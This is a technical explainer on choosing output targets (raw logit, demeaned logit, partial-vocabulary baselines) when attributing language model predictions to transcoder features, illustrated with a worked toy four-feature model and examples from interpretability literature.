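# Choosing output targets when attributing language model predictions to internal features

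## How a prediction is traced back to internal features

Attribution splits a number that a language model computed among the internal parts that produced it. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To find out why it ranked "Paris" first, a researcher picks a number to represent that prediction, called the attribution target, and works out how much each part contributed to it. Here, the parts are features, which are learned directions inside the model that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning people can understand. The target could be the score the model gave "Paris", the gap between that score and the score for "London", or the logarithm of the probability of "Paris". These targets can rank the same features quite differently, and a feature ranked at the top for one target may get no credit for another.

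Attributing predictions to internal features is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks through the computations inside them. Papers usually cover the choice of output target in a line or two of the methods section, but that choice is hard to understand without knowing how attribution divides a prediction among internal features.

### Scores, probabilities and a running sum

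A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use to test interpretability methods, has a vocabulary of a little over 50,000 tokens. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (its embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that processes each position separately.

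Each attention head or MLP reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector x at the last position of the prompt equals the embedding of the last token plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added there.

To turn x into a prediction, the model keeps one more vector for every token w in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector u_w, and takes the dot product:

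logit(w) = x · u_w

The logit is a score with no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(w) = exp(logit(w)) / Σ_v exp(logit(v))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a token's probability depends on every token's logit, while its own logit depends only on x and u_w.

Since x is a sum and the dot product is linear, each logit is a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logit of w as the sum of u_w's dot products with the embedding, each attention head's output and each MLP's output. Each term is positive if the component raised the token's score and negative if it lowered it. Splitting a logit this way is called direct logit attribution.

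The model normalizes the stream's vector before the unembedding and before each head and MLP reads it, which complicates the tracing. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division causes the difficulty because the standard deviation depends on all the components at once. Ferrando and colleagues, following Kobayashi and colleagues, point out that LayerNorm becomes a linear map plus a constant if one treats the standard deviation as fixed at its value on the prompt. At the final step, this doesn't change the ranking of contributions, since all of them are divided by the same number. But a component's score differs a little from the effect one would measure by deleting the component, because the deletion would also change the standard deviation.

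Reading internal vectors through the unembedding goes back to the logit lens of 2020. It applied the unembedding to GPT-2's residual stream partway through the network, skipping the later layers, and listed the top-scoring tokens. These were often nonsense in early layers and roughly the right kind of word in later ones, and they came closer to the final output with depth. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the sum of everything added to the residual stream up to a given layer, whereas direct logit attribution applies it to each added vector separately. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) cites a 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues for direct logit attribution. That framework also gave the residual stream its name. Later work divided the contributions further, down to single neurons and single source positions within one attention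 head.

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, shows this for an attention head with output a. Everything computed after the head is some function R(a), so the logits equal W_U a + W_U R(a), where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Direct logit attribution keeps the first term and drops the second. Suppose a head in an early layer copies the word "France" to the last position, and an MLP five layers later reads it and raises the score of Paris. The method gives the MLP all the direct credit and may give the head none, even though the model would not predict Paris without the head.

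### From neurons to features

Following the indirect effects means going through the MLPs, and an MLP is nonlinear. Its neurons also make poor units of explanation, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder gets around both problems. It is a wider network trained to reproduce the output of one MLP layer from the same input, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero on any given token. Each unit is a feature and has two vectors. The encoder vector e fixes when the feature is active:

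activation = ReLU(e · x + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, b is a learned constant, and x is the residual stream at the point where the MLP reads it. The feature adds its decoder vector d, scaled by its activation, to the stream. The transcoder's output is the sum of these contributions over all active features, plus a constant.

To test how interpretable these features are, Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 at random from a transcoder for one layer of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. They mixed these with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, an older kind of dictionary that reconstructs a model's activations instead of imitating a layer. They then read the texts on which each feature was most active, without knowing which dictionary it came from, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the others. The figure of 41 is probably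 generous, because they did the rating themselves and a feature's pattern tends to be clearest where it is most active. Still, some features have a striking pattern, such as one in GPT-2 small where the tokens that feed most directly into it include "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", endings of mostly Polish surnames.

What matters for attribution is how two features connect. Take an earlier feature with activation a and decoder vector d, and a later one, at the same position, with encoder vector e′. If the later feature is active, its ReLU passes the input through unchanged, so apart from the constant its activation is e′ · x. The vector x is a sum, and a·d is one of its terms. Hence the earlier feature contributes

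a × (d · e′)

to the later one. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that only the first factor depends on the prompt, while the second is a fixed property of the trained networks. The formula also has the same shape as direct logit attribution, with e′ standing where u_w stood.

### The replacement model and what it freezes

A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which transcoder features replace every MLP. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built theirs from cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version, with ten million features, matched the original's most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. The test set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80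 per cent confidence, which excludes the easy cases.

A copy that is only half right is an unreliable basis for explaining a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a second version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. It keeps the features but uses the attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds an error term at every position and layer, equal to the exact difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output.

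The attention patterns need freezing for the same reason as the denominators. A head's output at a position is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

head output = Σ_j α_j × OV(x_j)

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, OV is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies, and the weights α_j determine where it copies from. Multiplying by OV is linear, but the weights depend nonlinearly on the residual stream because the head computes them by applying its own softmax to products of residual stream vectors. Fixing the weights at their values on this prompt makes each head a linear map, so the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature activates.

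With the error terms included, the local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original model on its prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way inside. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. To measure the drift, they perturbed both models and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Attribution scores are therefore exact for the local replacement model but are only hypotheses about the original.

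Freezing attention loses information that no choice of target can recover. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Tracing back from the answer "B" led to features active on tokens that follow "(b)" in the list of options. The trace did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that knowledge had affected the answer by steering attention. The scores account for the information that reached the last position, but not for why the model fetched it from there.

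### The general formula

With everything but the feature thresholds linear, the contribution of a feature s to a target has a closed form:

attribution(s) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · (J_ℓ t)

The activation a_s is a single number. The vector d_s,ℓ is the feature's decoder vector into layer ℓ. An ordinary transcoder feature has only one decoder vector, so the sum over layers disappears. The vector t defines the target, and for a prediction it is in the space of the final residual stream. The matrix J_ℓ represents all the frozen linear paths from layer ℓ at the feature's position to the place where the target is read.

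Ameisen and colleagues expand J as a sum over paths. Each step of a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the attention weight α and the head's OV matrix. For a feature in the last layer at the last position, no steps remain, so if we ignore the final normalization, J is the identity and the formula reduces to a_s × (d_s · t). For a feature at an earlier position, every path to the prediction passes through at least one head. If that head gives the feature's position a weight of 0.1, it carries over a tenth of what it would with a weight of 1.

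These paths skip all later MLPs, so the formula still measures a direct effect. This effect is direct in a slightly wider sense than Wendler's because it includes transport through later heads. Effects that run through later MLPs appear as chains of features, in which s contributes to a later feature and that feature contributes to the target. An attribution graph records all these links for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the error terms, and one logit node for each of a few likely output tokens. Ameisen and colleagues say their core logic is essentially the same as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer features. They add the error nodes and prune the graph more globally, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues worked backwards greedily from one feature, keeping the strongest contributors at each step.

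One such graph is for a prompt about a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Given the full name followed by "(N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right places, and these feed features that promote the token "DAG" itself. Ameisen and colleagues use the label "say X" for features that raise the score of an output X.

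The contributions to a target from features, embeddings and error terms, together with the constants from biases, sum to the target's value, so it is fair to describe attribution as dividing a number among features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove the difficulty of assigning credit in a nonlinear system. Some of the difficulty remains in multi-step paths, which a researcher can inspect, and some in the frozen attention patterns. They worry that the transcoder may hide more of it by learning a linear shortcut that is often right where the real MLP does something more complicated.

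### Choosing a target means choosing t

The activations, decoder vectors and paths in the formula come from the model, its transcoders and the prompt, but the researcher chooses t. Setting t to the unembedding vector u_Paris makes the target the logit of Paris, and setting it to u_Paris − u_London makes the target the difference between the Paris and London logits. More generally, if the target is Σ_w c_w logit(w), then t = Σ_w c_w u_w, so choosing the target means choosing a weight c_w for each token in the vocabulary. The researcher can also set t to a feature's encoder vector to explain why that feature was active.

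If the target is something other than a weighted sum, such as a probability, t is the gradient of the target with respect to the final residual stream. The contributions then describe how the target would respond to small changes, and they may not add up to the target's value.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that computes attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default it starts from the most likely next tokens, but it accepts arbitrary functions of the logits, including the difference between two of them. Users can therefore easily change what the graph explains, and the graph will look equally authoritative whichever function they choose.

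### A model with four features

The consequences are easy to check by hand in a toy case. Suppose a model has read "The capital of France is" and its vocabulary has only four tokens: Paris, London, Rome and "the". Four features are active, and each adds a fixed amount to each logit. The model has no embeddings, error terms, biases, normalization or later layers, so these features alone determine the logits.

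| | Paris | London | Rome | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Feature B ("say a capital") | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature C ("France") | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature D ("Britain") | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.657 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.012 |

The model predicts Paris with a probability of about two thirds. Which feature caused that?

Feature A adds more to Paris's logit than any other feature does, but it adds the same amount to every other token's logit. Deleting it doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax ignores a constant added to all logits. Feature B makes a capital city more likely without favouring any of the three cities. Removing feature C changes the logits to 5, 6, 5 and 3, which makes London the top prediction, so C looks like the cause if the question is why the model answered Paris rather than another capital. If the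 question is why it named a city at all, the cause looks like B. Feature D doesn't change Paris's logit, but it lowers Paris's probability by raising a rival's logit.

In vector form, let the final residual stream have four coordinates, one per token, so that u_Paris = (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Feature B then has, say, activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 1, 1, 0). For a target t = (t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄) the formula gives:

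- A: 3(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄)
- B: 2(t₁ + t₂ + t₃)
- C: 2t₁
- D: t₂

The four scores sum to 7t₁ + 6t₂ + 5t₃ + 3t₄, which is the target's value. Choosing a target that is a weighted sum of logits means choosing the weights t₁ through t₄. A drops out when these weights sum to zero and can rank first when they don't.

Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so unembedding vectors overlap and a feature that raises one token's logit also slightly changes the logits of many others. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that clearly promotes the number 15 but whose most strongly raised tokens also include "gag", "duty" and "temper". They think these unrelated tokens are harmless, since "duty" is unlikely to come next in the contexts where the feature is active. But a target that compares a token with the entire vocabulary still includes the feature's effects on them.

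Some features raise the logits of many tokens together. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where a sensible answer is a two-digit number above 37. They ranked the features of the second-to-last MLP layer by how much their activations varied over 100 prompts of this form, kept the top k, set the rest to zero and measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, but adding the 24th feature reduced it sharply. Direct logit attribution showed that this feature raised all the two-digit tokens about equally, which Dunefsky and colleagues suggest might explain the drop.

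The explanation seems incomplete, because an exactly equal boost to every year would leave the ratios between the years' probabilities unchanged. The harm must therefore come from small differences between the boosts or from effects that direct logit attribution leaves out, which could include effects through the one remaining layer. It is also unclear which toy feature this one resembles, because the measurement covered only the hundred two-digit tokens. If the feature raises the rest of the vocabulary by the same amount, it is like A. If it raises only numbers, it is much closer to B, and a researcher asking why the model produced a number at all would want to keep it.

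## Attributing to the raw logit of one token

The simplest target is the logit of the token the model predicted, with nothing subtracted from it. In the general formula, t becomes that token's unembedding vector, and a feature's score is the amount it added to that logit. The score is easy to compute and check, but the feature with the highest score may have no effect on the prediction.

### Computing the scores

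The only complication is the final normalization. If σ is the standard deviation of the final residual stream x, γ and β are LayerNorm's learned scale and shift, and b_w is a bias that some models add to each token's logit, then

logit(w) = [γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ + β] · u_w + b_w

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Once σ is frozen, everything here is linear in x apart from the constants, and the procedure is:

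1. Take the unembedding vector u_w and multiply each coordinate by the matching coordinate of γ.
2. Subtract the mean of the resulting coordinates and divide by σ, using the value from the model's run on this prompt. The result is t.
3. For each active feature at the last position, multiply its activation by the dot product of its decoder vector and t. For a feature at an earlier position, first carry the decoder vector along the frozen attention paths.
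4. Take the dot product of t with each embedding, each error term and each constant that the layers add to the residual stream.
5. Add β · u_w + b_w, the constants that enter after the division by σ.

Step 2 subtracts the mean from t, which gives the same dot product as subtracting it from x. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama 2 and other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

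TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying GPT-2-style models, has a function called logit_attrs that does much of this. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) takes a stack of vectors that together make up the residual stream, centres them if the model uses LayerNorm, divides them all by the one recorded scale, and takes their dot products with the token's direction. The function doesn't multiply by γ, so it relies on the user having loaded the model with an option that folds γ into the unembedding vectors. It also doesn't add the unembedding bias.

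### The completeness test

The scores, including the constants, should sum to the logit the model computed. This completeness test catches most mistakes in the procedure, such as a missing component, a forgotten bias, or the wrong normalization scale. An easy mistake is to normalize each component by its own standard deviation. TransformerLens offers that option for the logit lens, where each vector stands in for a complete residual stream, but scores computed that way won't sum to the logit.

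In the toy model, feature A contributes 3 to Paris's logit, B and C contribute 2 each, and D contributes 0. These contributions sum to the logit of 7. If the model also had a bias of 1 for Paris, the logit would be 8, but the contributions would still sum to 7. The remaining 1 would not be attributed to any feature, because the model adds the bias on every prompt.

A test can pass even when the bias is missing. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* runs GPT-2 small on eight prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is Mary. It averages the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and gets 3.552 both from the model's output and from projecting the final residual stream by hand. The hand calculation leaves out the bias, but the two averages agree because each pair of names appears twice with the roles swapped,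 so the bias's effects on the two prompts cancel.

On a single prompt, the bias from the final LayerNorm would not cancel. According to the notebook, it raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's. In the two John-and-Mary prompts, the model's logit for the correct name is higher by 3.337 when Mary is right and 3.202 when John is. Allowing for the bias, the residual stream must have supplied about 4.3 in the first case and only 2.2 in the second. The total differences are nearly equal, but the part that features can explain is about twice as large when Mary is right.

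GPT-2's original design has no unembedding bias. TransformerLens creates one when it folds in the normalization, by multiplying β by the unembedding vectors. The notebook describes this bias as roughly the frequencies of single tokens in text. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* gives some support for this, reporting a correlation of 0.656 between the final bias and the logarithm of token frequency across a sample of 300,000 tokens. The match is far from perfect, but it is enough to make the bias a kind of prior that favours common words regardless of the prompt.

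Passing the test shows only that the arithmetic is right. The error terms guarantee that the sum matches, so it helps to report how much of the logit comes from them. Large scores can also cancel each other, because later layers sometimes remove what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, as *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) discusses.

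### Why the top-ranked feature may change nothing

The raw-logit scores for the toy model look different beside the effect of deleting each feature.

| Feature | Contribution to Paris's logit | Probability of Paris without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.657 |
| B ("say a capital") | 2 | 0.610 |
| C ("France") | 2 | 0.206 |
| D ("Britain") | 0 | 0.776 |

The probability is 0.657 with all four features, so deleting the top-ranked feature doesn't change it. B and C tie in the ranking, but deleting C lowers the probability far more than deleting B.

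The proof that A can't matter takes one line. Add a constant c to every logit:

exp(logit(w) + c) / Σ_v exp(logit(v) + c) = e^c exp(logit(w)) / (e^c Σ_v exp(logit(v))) = p(w)

The factor e^c appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. c has to be the same for every token, but it can differ between prompts. A feature that adds 3 to all logits on one prompt and 50 on another therefore affects neither prediction.

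Conversely, two sets of logits that give identical probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every logit, because log p(w) equals logit(w) minus the log of the softmax denominator, which is the same for every token. Softmax therefore discards only this constant. The probabilities depend on the differences between logits, while a raw logit also includes their overall level.

So one can change raw-logit scores at will without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose feature D, in addition to its 1 for London, added 10 to every logit. The logits would be 17, 16, 15 and 13, and the probabilities would not change. But D would now contribute 10 to Paris, and a researcher using the raw logit would conclude that D, the "Britain" feature, was the main reason the model answered Paris.

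*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes this trick on a real image classifier. The modification computed a value from activations in one of the network's late layers and added ten times that value to every class score. The output probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a class score, changed radically. Training would not undo the modification, because both versions of the network have the same loss.

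The observation predates language model interpretability. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, points out that if a unit has the same weight into every output class, its contribution cancels in the softmax and so does not affect the output.

#### Models that cap their logits

Shift-invariance holds for softmax, but some models do something else to the logits first. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), which is about compressing the last matrix of a language model, gives the exact condition. If g is everything the model does to the logits before softmax, a shared shift is harmless when

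softmax(g(z + c)) = softmax(g(z)) for all logits z and constants c

Dividing by a temperature and adding a fixed bias both satisfy this. Soft-capping doesn't, because it replaces each logit z with s · tanh(z/s), which keeps every value between −s and s by squeezing large logits more than small ones.

A cap of s = 8 on the toy model changes the logits from 7, 6, 5 and 3 to roughly 5.6, 5.1, 4.4 and 2.9, which gives Paris a probability of about 0.51. Without feature A, the logits before the cap are 4, 3, 2 and 0. The cap barely changes these, and Paris's probability rises to 0.61. So A adds 3 to Paris's logit before the cap but makes Paris less likely. The completeness test also needs care in a capped model, because the contributions sum to the logit before the cap (7), not the one the model outputs (5.6).

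### Where shared shifts come from

Feature A is artificial. To shift all logits equally, a real feature's decoder vector would need to have the same dot product with every unembedding vector, which in GPT-2 small means satisfying more than 50,000 equations with 768 numbers. Real features are more likely to shift every logit by a shared amount plus an amount that varies by token. The shared shift appears whenever the decoder vector points partly along a direction that most of the unembedding vectors have in common.

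Training does little to prevent this. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the logit of token v is p(v), minus 1 if v is the token that actually came next. These gradients sum to 1 − 1 = 0 over the vocabulary, so the loss never directly pushes all the logits up or down together, though they may still shift together as a side effect of other changes to the weights. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), which trains a strong model on a mixture of its own logits and a weaker model's, uses second derivatives to show that the loss has no curvature along a shift of all the logits. It uses this result to explain why such shifts can appear after training.

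The arbitrary offset in a raw logit can be large. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports a raw logit of around −100 for GPT-2's target token and calls the offset arbitrary. In the TransformerLens notebook, the correct answer to a similar prompt about John and Mary has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70 per cent. The notebook loads GPT-2 small with an option that removes the part common to all the unembedding vectors, which accounts for most of a gap that size. A raw logit has no meaning by itself, so a likely token can have a raw logit of −100.

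The contributions to the logit of a token the model strongly favours may therefore have to add up to a large negative number, most of which would be the shift shared by all tokens. How this affects the ranking of features depends on where the shift comes from, which can't be determined from a total logit of −100 alone. If the shift came from the final bias, the features' scores and ranking would not change. If it were spread thinly over thousands of features, the ranking would change only a little. If a few features supplied most of it, their large negative scores would dominate the list.

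Loading options also affect which scores you get. The default bridge in TransformerLens 3.0 keeps a model's published weights, so its logits match the original's, whereas the notebook's options change the logits. The same call to logit_attrs can therefore return raw-logit scores in one setup and scores with the vocabulary average already subtracted in another, and the output doesn't indicate which.

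### What the raw logit is good for

The raw logit still has two advantages. It is a linear function of the final residual stream once σ is frozen, so the scores are exact and can be summed over any group of features. It also requires no foil, the alternative token whose logit is subtracted in a logit difference. The choice of foil can change the attributions, and when a prompt has many plausible continuations, there may be no good foil.

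Because of these advantages, some recent work attributes logits instead of probabilities. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does this and passes the scores backwards through the network. It doesn't freeze attention as the replacement model does, and because it approximates the softmax inside attention, the scores no longer sum exactly to the target. On a normalized measure of the gap between that sum and the target, it scored 0.73, against 1.01 for multiplying inputs by gradients and 6.59 for gradients alone. Attribution to the raw logit is exact only if everything between the features and the logit is also linear.

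The same paper reports that stopping at the logit misses suppressive components, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that push down the correct name in the John-and-Mary task. This seems too broad, because the TransformerLens notebook also stops before the softmax and finds two such heads, in the last two layers, with large negative contributions to the difference between the two names' logits. Attributing to a single raw logit does miss components like feature D, which lowers a token's probability only by raising a rival token's logit.

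An easy safeguard is to look at a feature's effect on every token instead of just one. TransformerLens' documentation recommends this for investigating a specific component, and warns that choosing the tokens is "both important and difficult". In the toy table, this check would reveal that Feature A has the same effect on every token, since its row is 3, 3, 3, 3.

The raw logit is least misleading when the researcher keeps the token fixed and changes something in the model, for example by deleting a feature and recording how far Paris's logit falls. The overall level of the logits then cancels between the two runs unless the intervention changed it, which can easily happen. Deleting both A and D from the toy model lowers Paris's logit from 7 to 4 but raises its probability from 0.657 to 0.776. Chen and colleagues warn that in real models, too, a change in a raw logit may be mostly a shift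 in the logits of the whole vocabulary and may go in the opposite direction to the probability.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies how later parts of a model compensate for a deleted component, and it centres the logits at every position so that their average is zero. Without centring, a boost to all tokens at once could be mistaken for a recovery of the correct one. Centring also hides any repair that raises every logit equally, but such repair wouldn't change the output. Experimenters who prefer raw logits can get most of the protection that centring gives by recording the average logit before and after each intervention. If the average barely changes, the change in the token's raw logit is safe to interpret.

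## Attributing to a logit minus the vocabulary average

A token's raw logit combines its lead over the other tokens with the overall level of all the logits, which softmax discards. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary before attribution removes that level and gives what researchers call the demeaned or centred logit. Features that raise every token's logit equally then get a score of zero. The subtraction adds almost no computation.

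### Subtracting the average

If the vocabulary has V tokens, the target is

demeaned logit(w) = logit(w) − (1/V) Σ_v logit(v)

Each logit is the dot product of the final residual stream x with an unembedding vector, so the average logit is the dot product of x with the average unembedding vector, ū. Therefore

demeaned logit(w) = x · (u_w − ū)

A researcher computes ū once per model and follows the same steps as for the raw logit, with u_w − ū in place of u_w. If the model adds a bias to each token's logit, the researcher must also subtract the average bias. LayerNorm's mean subtraction doesn't replace subtracting ū, because it averages over the coordinates of one vector, whereas ū is an average over tokens.

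A feature that adds c to every logit also adds c to the average, so its score is c − c = 0. The target is still a weighted sum of logits, with weight 1 − 1/V on the chosen token and −1/V on every other token. The scores therefore still sum exactly to the target, so the completeness test works as before, with the demeaned logit as the total.

In the toy model, the average logit is 5.25, so Paris's demeaned logit is 1.75 and t is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The shares below are percentages of the total absolute attribution, the sum of the scores' absolute values.

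| Feature | Raw logit | Share | Demeaned logit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 43% | 0 | 0% |
| B ("say a capital") | 2 | 29% | 0.5 | 22% |
| C ("France") | 2 | 29% | 1.5 | 67% |
| D ("Britain") | 0 | 0% | −0.25 | 11% |
| Total | 7 | | 1.75 | |

C no longer ties with B and now has the highest score, as it should, because deleting C damages the prediction most. D correctly gets a negative score, since it makes Paris less likely. If D also added 10 to every logit, its score would stay at −0.25, because the average would rise by 10 too.

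Demeaning also helps when a researcher deletes features and records the change. Deleting A and D together makes Paris more likely but lowers its raw logit, while its demeaned logit rises from 1.75 to 2.

### Where researchers use it

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) centred all logits in their study of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how much each layer mattered to the most likely token in two ways. One was direct logit attribution to the token's centred logit. The other was the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

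They expected replacing a layer to have at least as large an effect as its direct contribution, because the replacement could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the effect was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. They traced this to later layers compensating for the change. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after they disabled an earlier one, and MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less.

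Both measures use centred logits, so a shift shared by all tokens can't explain the disagreement, but a change of scale could contribute to it. Replacing a layer changes the size of the final residual stream, and the normalization then rescales all the centred logits by the same factor. McGrath and colleagues held that factor fixed for the first measure.

TransformerLens can centre the model instead of the target. Its loading option center_unembed subtracts the mean unembedding vector ū from every unembedding vector, so the raw logits are already demeaned and subtracting their average again changes nothing.

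Centring the model can change its predictions if it caps its logits. In the toy model with a cap of 8, centring the logits before the cap raises the probability of Paris from about 0.51 to about 0.65. Subtracting the mean only from the attribution target avoids this because it doesn't change the model's computation.

The logit nodes of attribution graphs probably use the demeaned logit too, both in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues and by default in circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues. The general edge formula works with either target, so it is worth recomputing an edge before relying on a particular graph:

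1. Pick a feature in the last layer at the last position, where no attention head comes between the feature and the output.
2. Multiply its activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with u_w, applying the final normalization.
3. Repeat with u_w − ū.

The edge in the graph should match one of the two products. If the products are equal for every feature, the unembedding vectors were probably centred when the model loaded.

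The target also affects which nodes remain in the graph after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the logits. Suppose the toy model is a graph with four edges into the Paris node. With the raw logit, A and B reach only 71 per cent, so the pruned graph keeps A, B and C. With the demeaned logit, C and B reach 89 per cent, so pruning removes A. In a real graph, features that feed into A would also receive part of its influence, so a raw target could fill the graph with the causes of a feature that has no effect on the prediction.

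Both pruned graphs leave out D, yet deleting D changes Paris's probability by 12 percentage points, while deleting B changes it by less than 5.

### What the average stands for

B outscores D because the average weights every token equally, however unlikely the token is. B's whole score comes from "the", the only token it doesn't raise, which has a probability of 0.012. D raises London, the strongest rival, but London has the same weight in the average as "the".

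The demeaned logit is the target token's average lead over every token in the vocabulary, including its lead of zero over itself. Paris's leads are 0, 1, 2 and 4, which average 1.75. The demeaned logit also equals the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. So Paris's probability is e^1.75, or about 5.75, times the geometric mean of the four probabilities, which is 0.114.

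In a real model, that average covers thousands of tokens the model would almost never produce at that point. After "The capital of France is", these include word endings, punctuation from computer code and fragments of other languages. Attributing to the demeaned logit therefore mostly explains why the model gave Paris a higher logit than tokens that make no sense there.

This is why features that promote a whole plausible class still score highly. If a feature adds h to each of k tokens, including the target, its score is

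h × (1 − k/V)

In the toy model, B raises three of the four tokens and keeps only a quarter of its raw score. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a feature like B that raised 200 capital cities would keep 99.6 per cent. C, which raises only Paris, would keep almost all of its score, so the two would be nearly tied, as they are under the raw logit. A feature like D, which adds 1 to the logit of a single rival, would score −0.00002. The toy model therefore overstates how well demeaning separates features. In a large vocabulary, demeaning removes A but does little to separate B from C or to reveal D.

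Demeaning has another advantage at this scale. Suppose another feature, E, leaves the 200 capitals alone and lowers the other 49,800 tokens by 2. E has the same effect on the probabilities as a feature that adds 2 to every capital, because the two differ only by a shift of 2 across all tokens. The demeaned logit gives both features a score of 1.992. A raw-logit ranking would omit E because it contributes nothing to Paris's raw logit.

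The demeaned logit can also move in the opposite direction from the probability. A new feature that added 2 to the Paris logit and 4 to the London logit would raise the average by 1.5, so its score for Paris would be 0.5. But London would overtake Paris, and the probability of Paris would fall from 0.657 to 0.267. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same feature would score almost 2. A positive score means that a feature raised the token's logit relative to the average logit, but it may have raised a strong rival's logit much more.

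### Averaging over part of the vocabulary

The average doesn't have to cover the whole vocabulary. A more general target is

logit(w) − Σ_v q_v logit(v)

where the weights q_v are fixed numbers that sum to 1. The second term is the baseline, and any baseline of this kind removes shared shifts and keeps the sum exact. Setting every q_v to 1/V gives the demeaned logit. If the weights are instead the model's own probabilities, the resulting attribution is that of the log-probability, which behaves differently as the model becomes certain.

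Changing the set of tokens in the average changes the scores for Paris considerably:

| Tokens in the average | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Paris, London and Rome | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| "the" only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A scores zero in every row. B scores zero when the average covers only cities, because it raises the logits of all three equally. With "the" as the baseline, B ties with C. Averaging over a full-sized vocabulary gives results much like this last row, because almost every token in the vocabulary is irrelevant to the prompt.

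Leaving the target token out of the average doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. Leaving out Paris gives a factor of 4/3 for the four-token average and 3/2 for the three-city average. With 50,000 tokens, the factor is very close to 1.

Comparing two baselines can show what kind of feature one has found. For example, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's study of GPT-2 small found a feature that raised all the two-digit tokens about equally, but left it unclear whether the feature raised every token or only numbers. Subtracting the average over those hundred tokens would give the feature a score near zero in either case. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would also give a score near zero if the feature raised every token, but would barely change the score if it raised only numbers.

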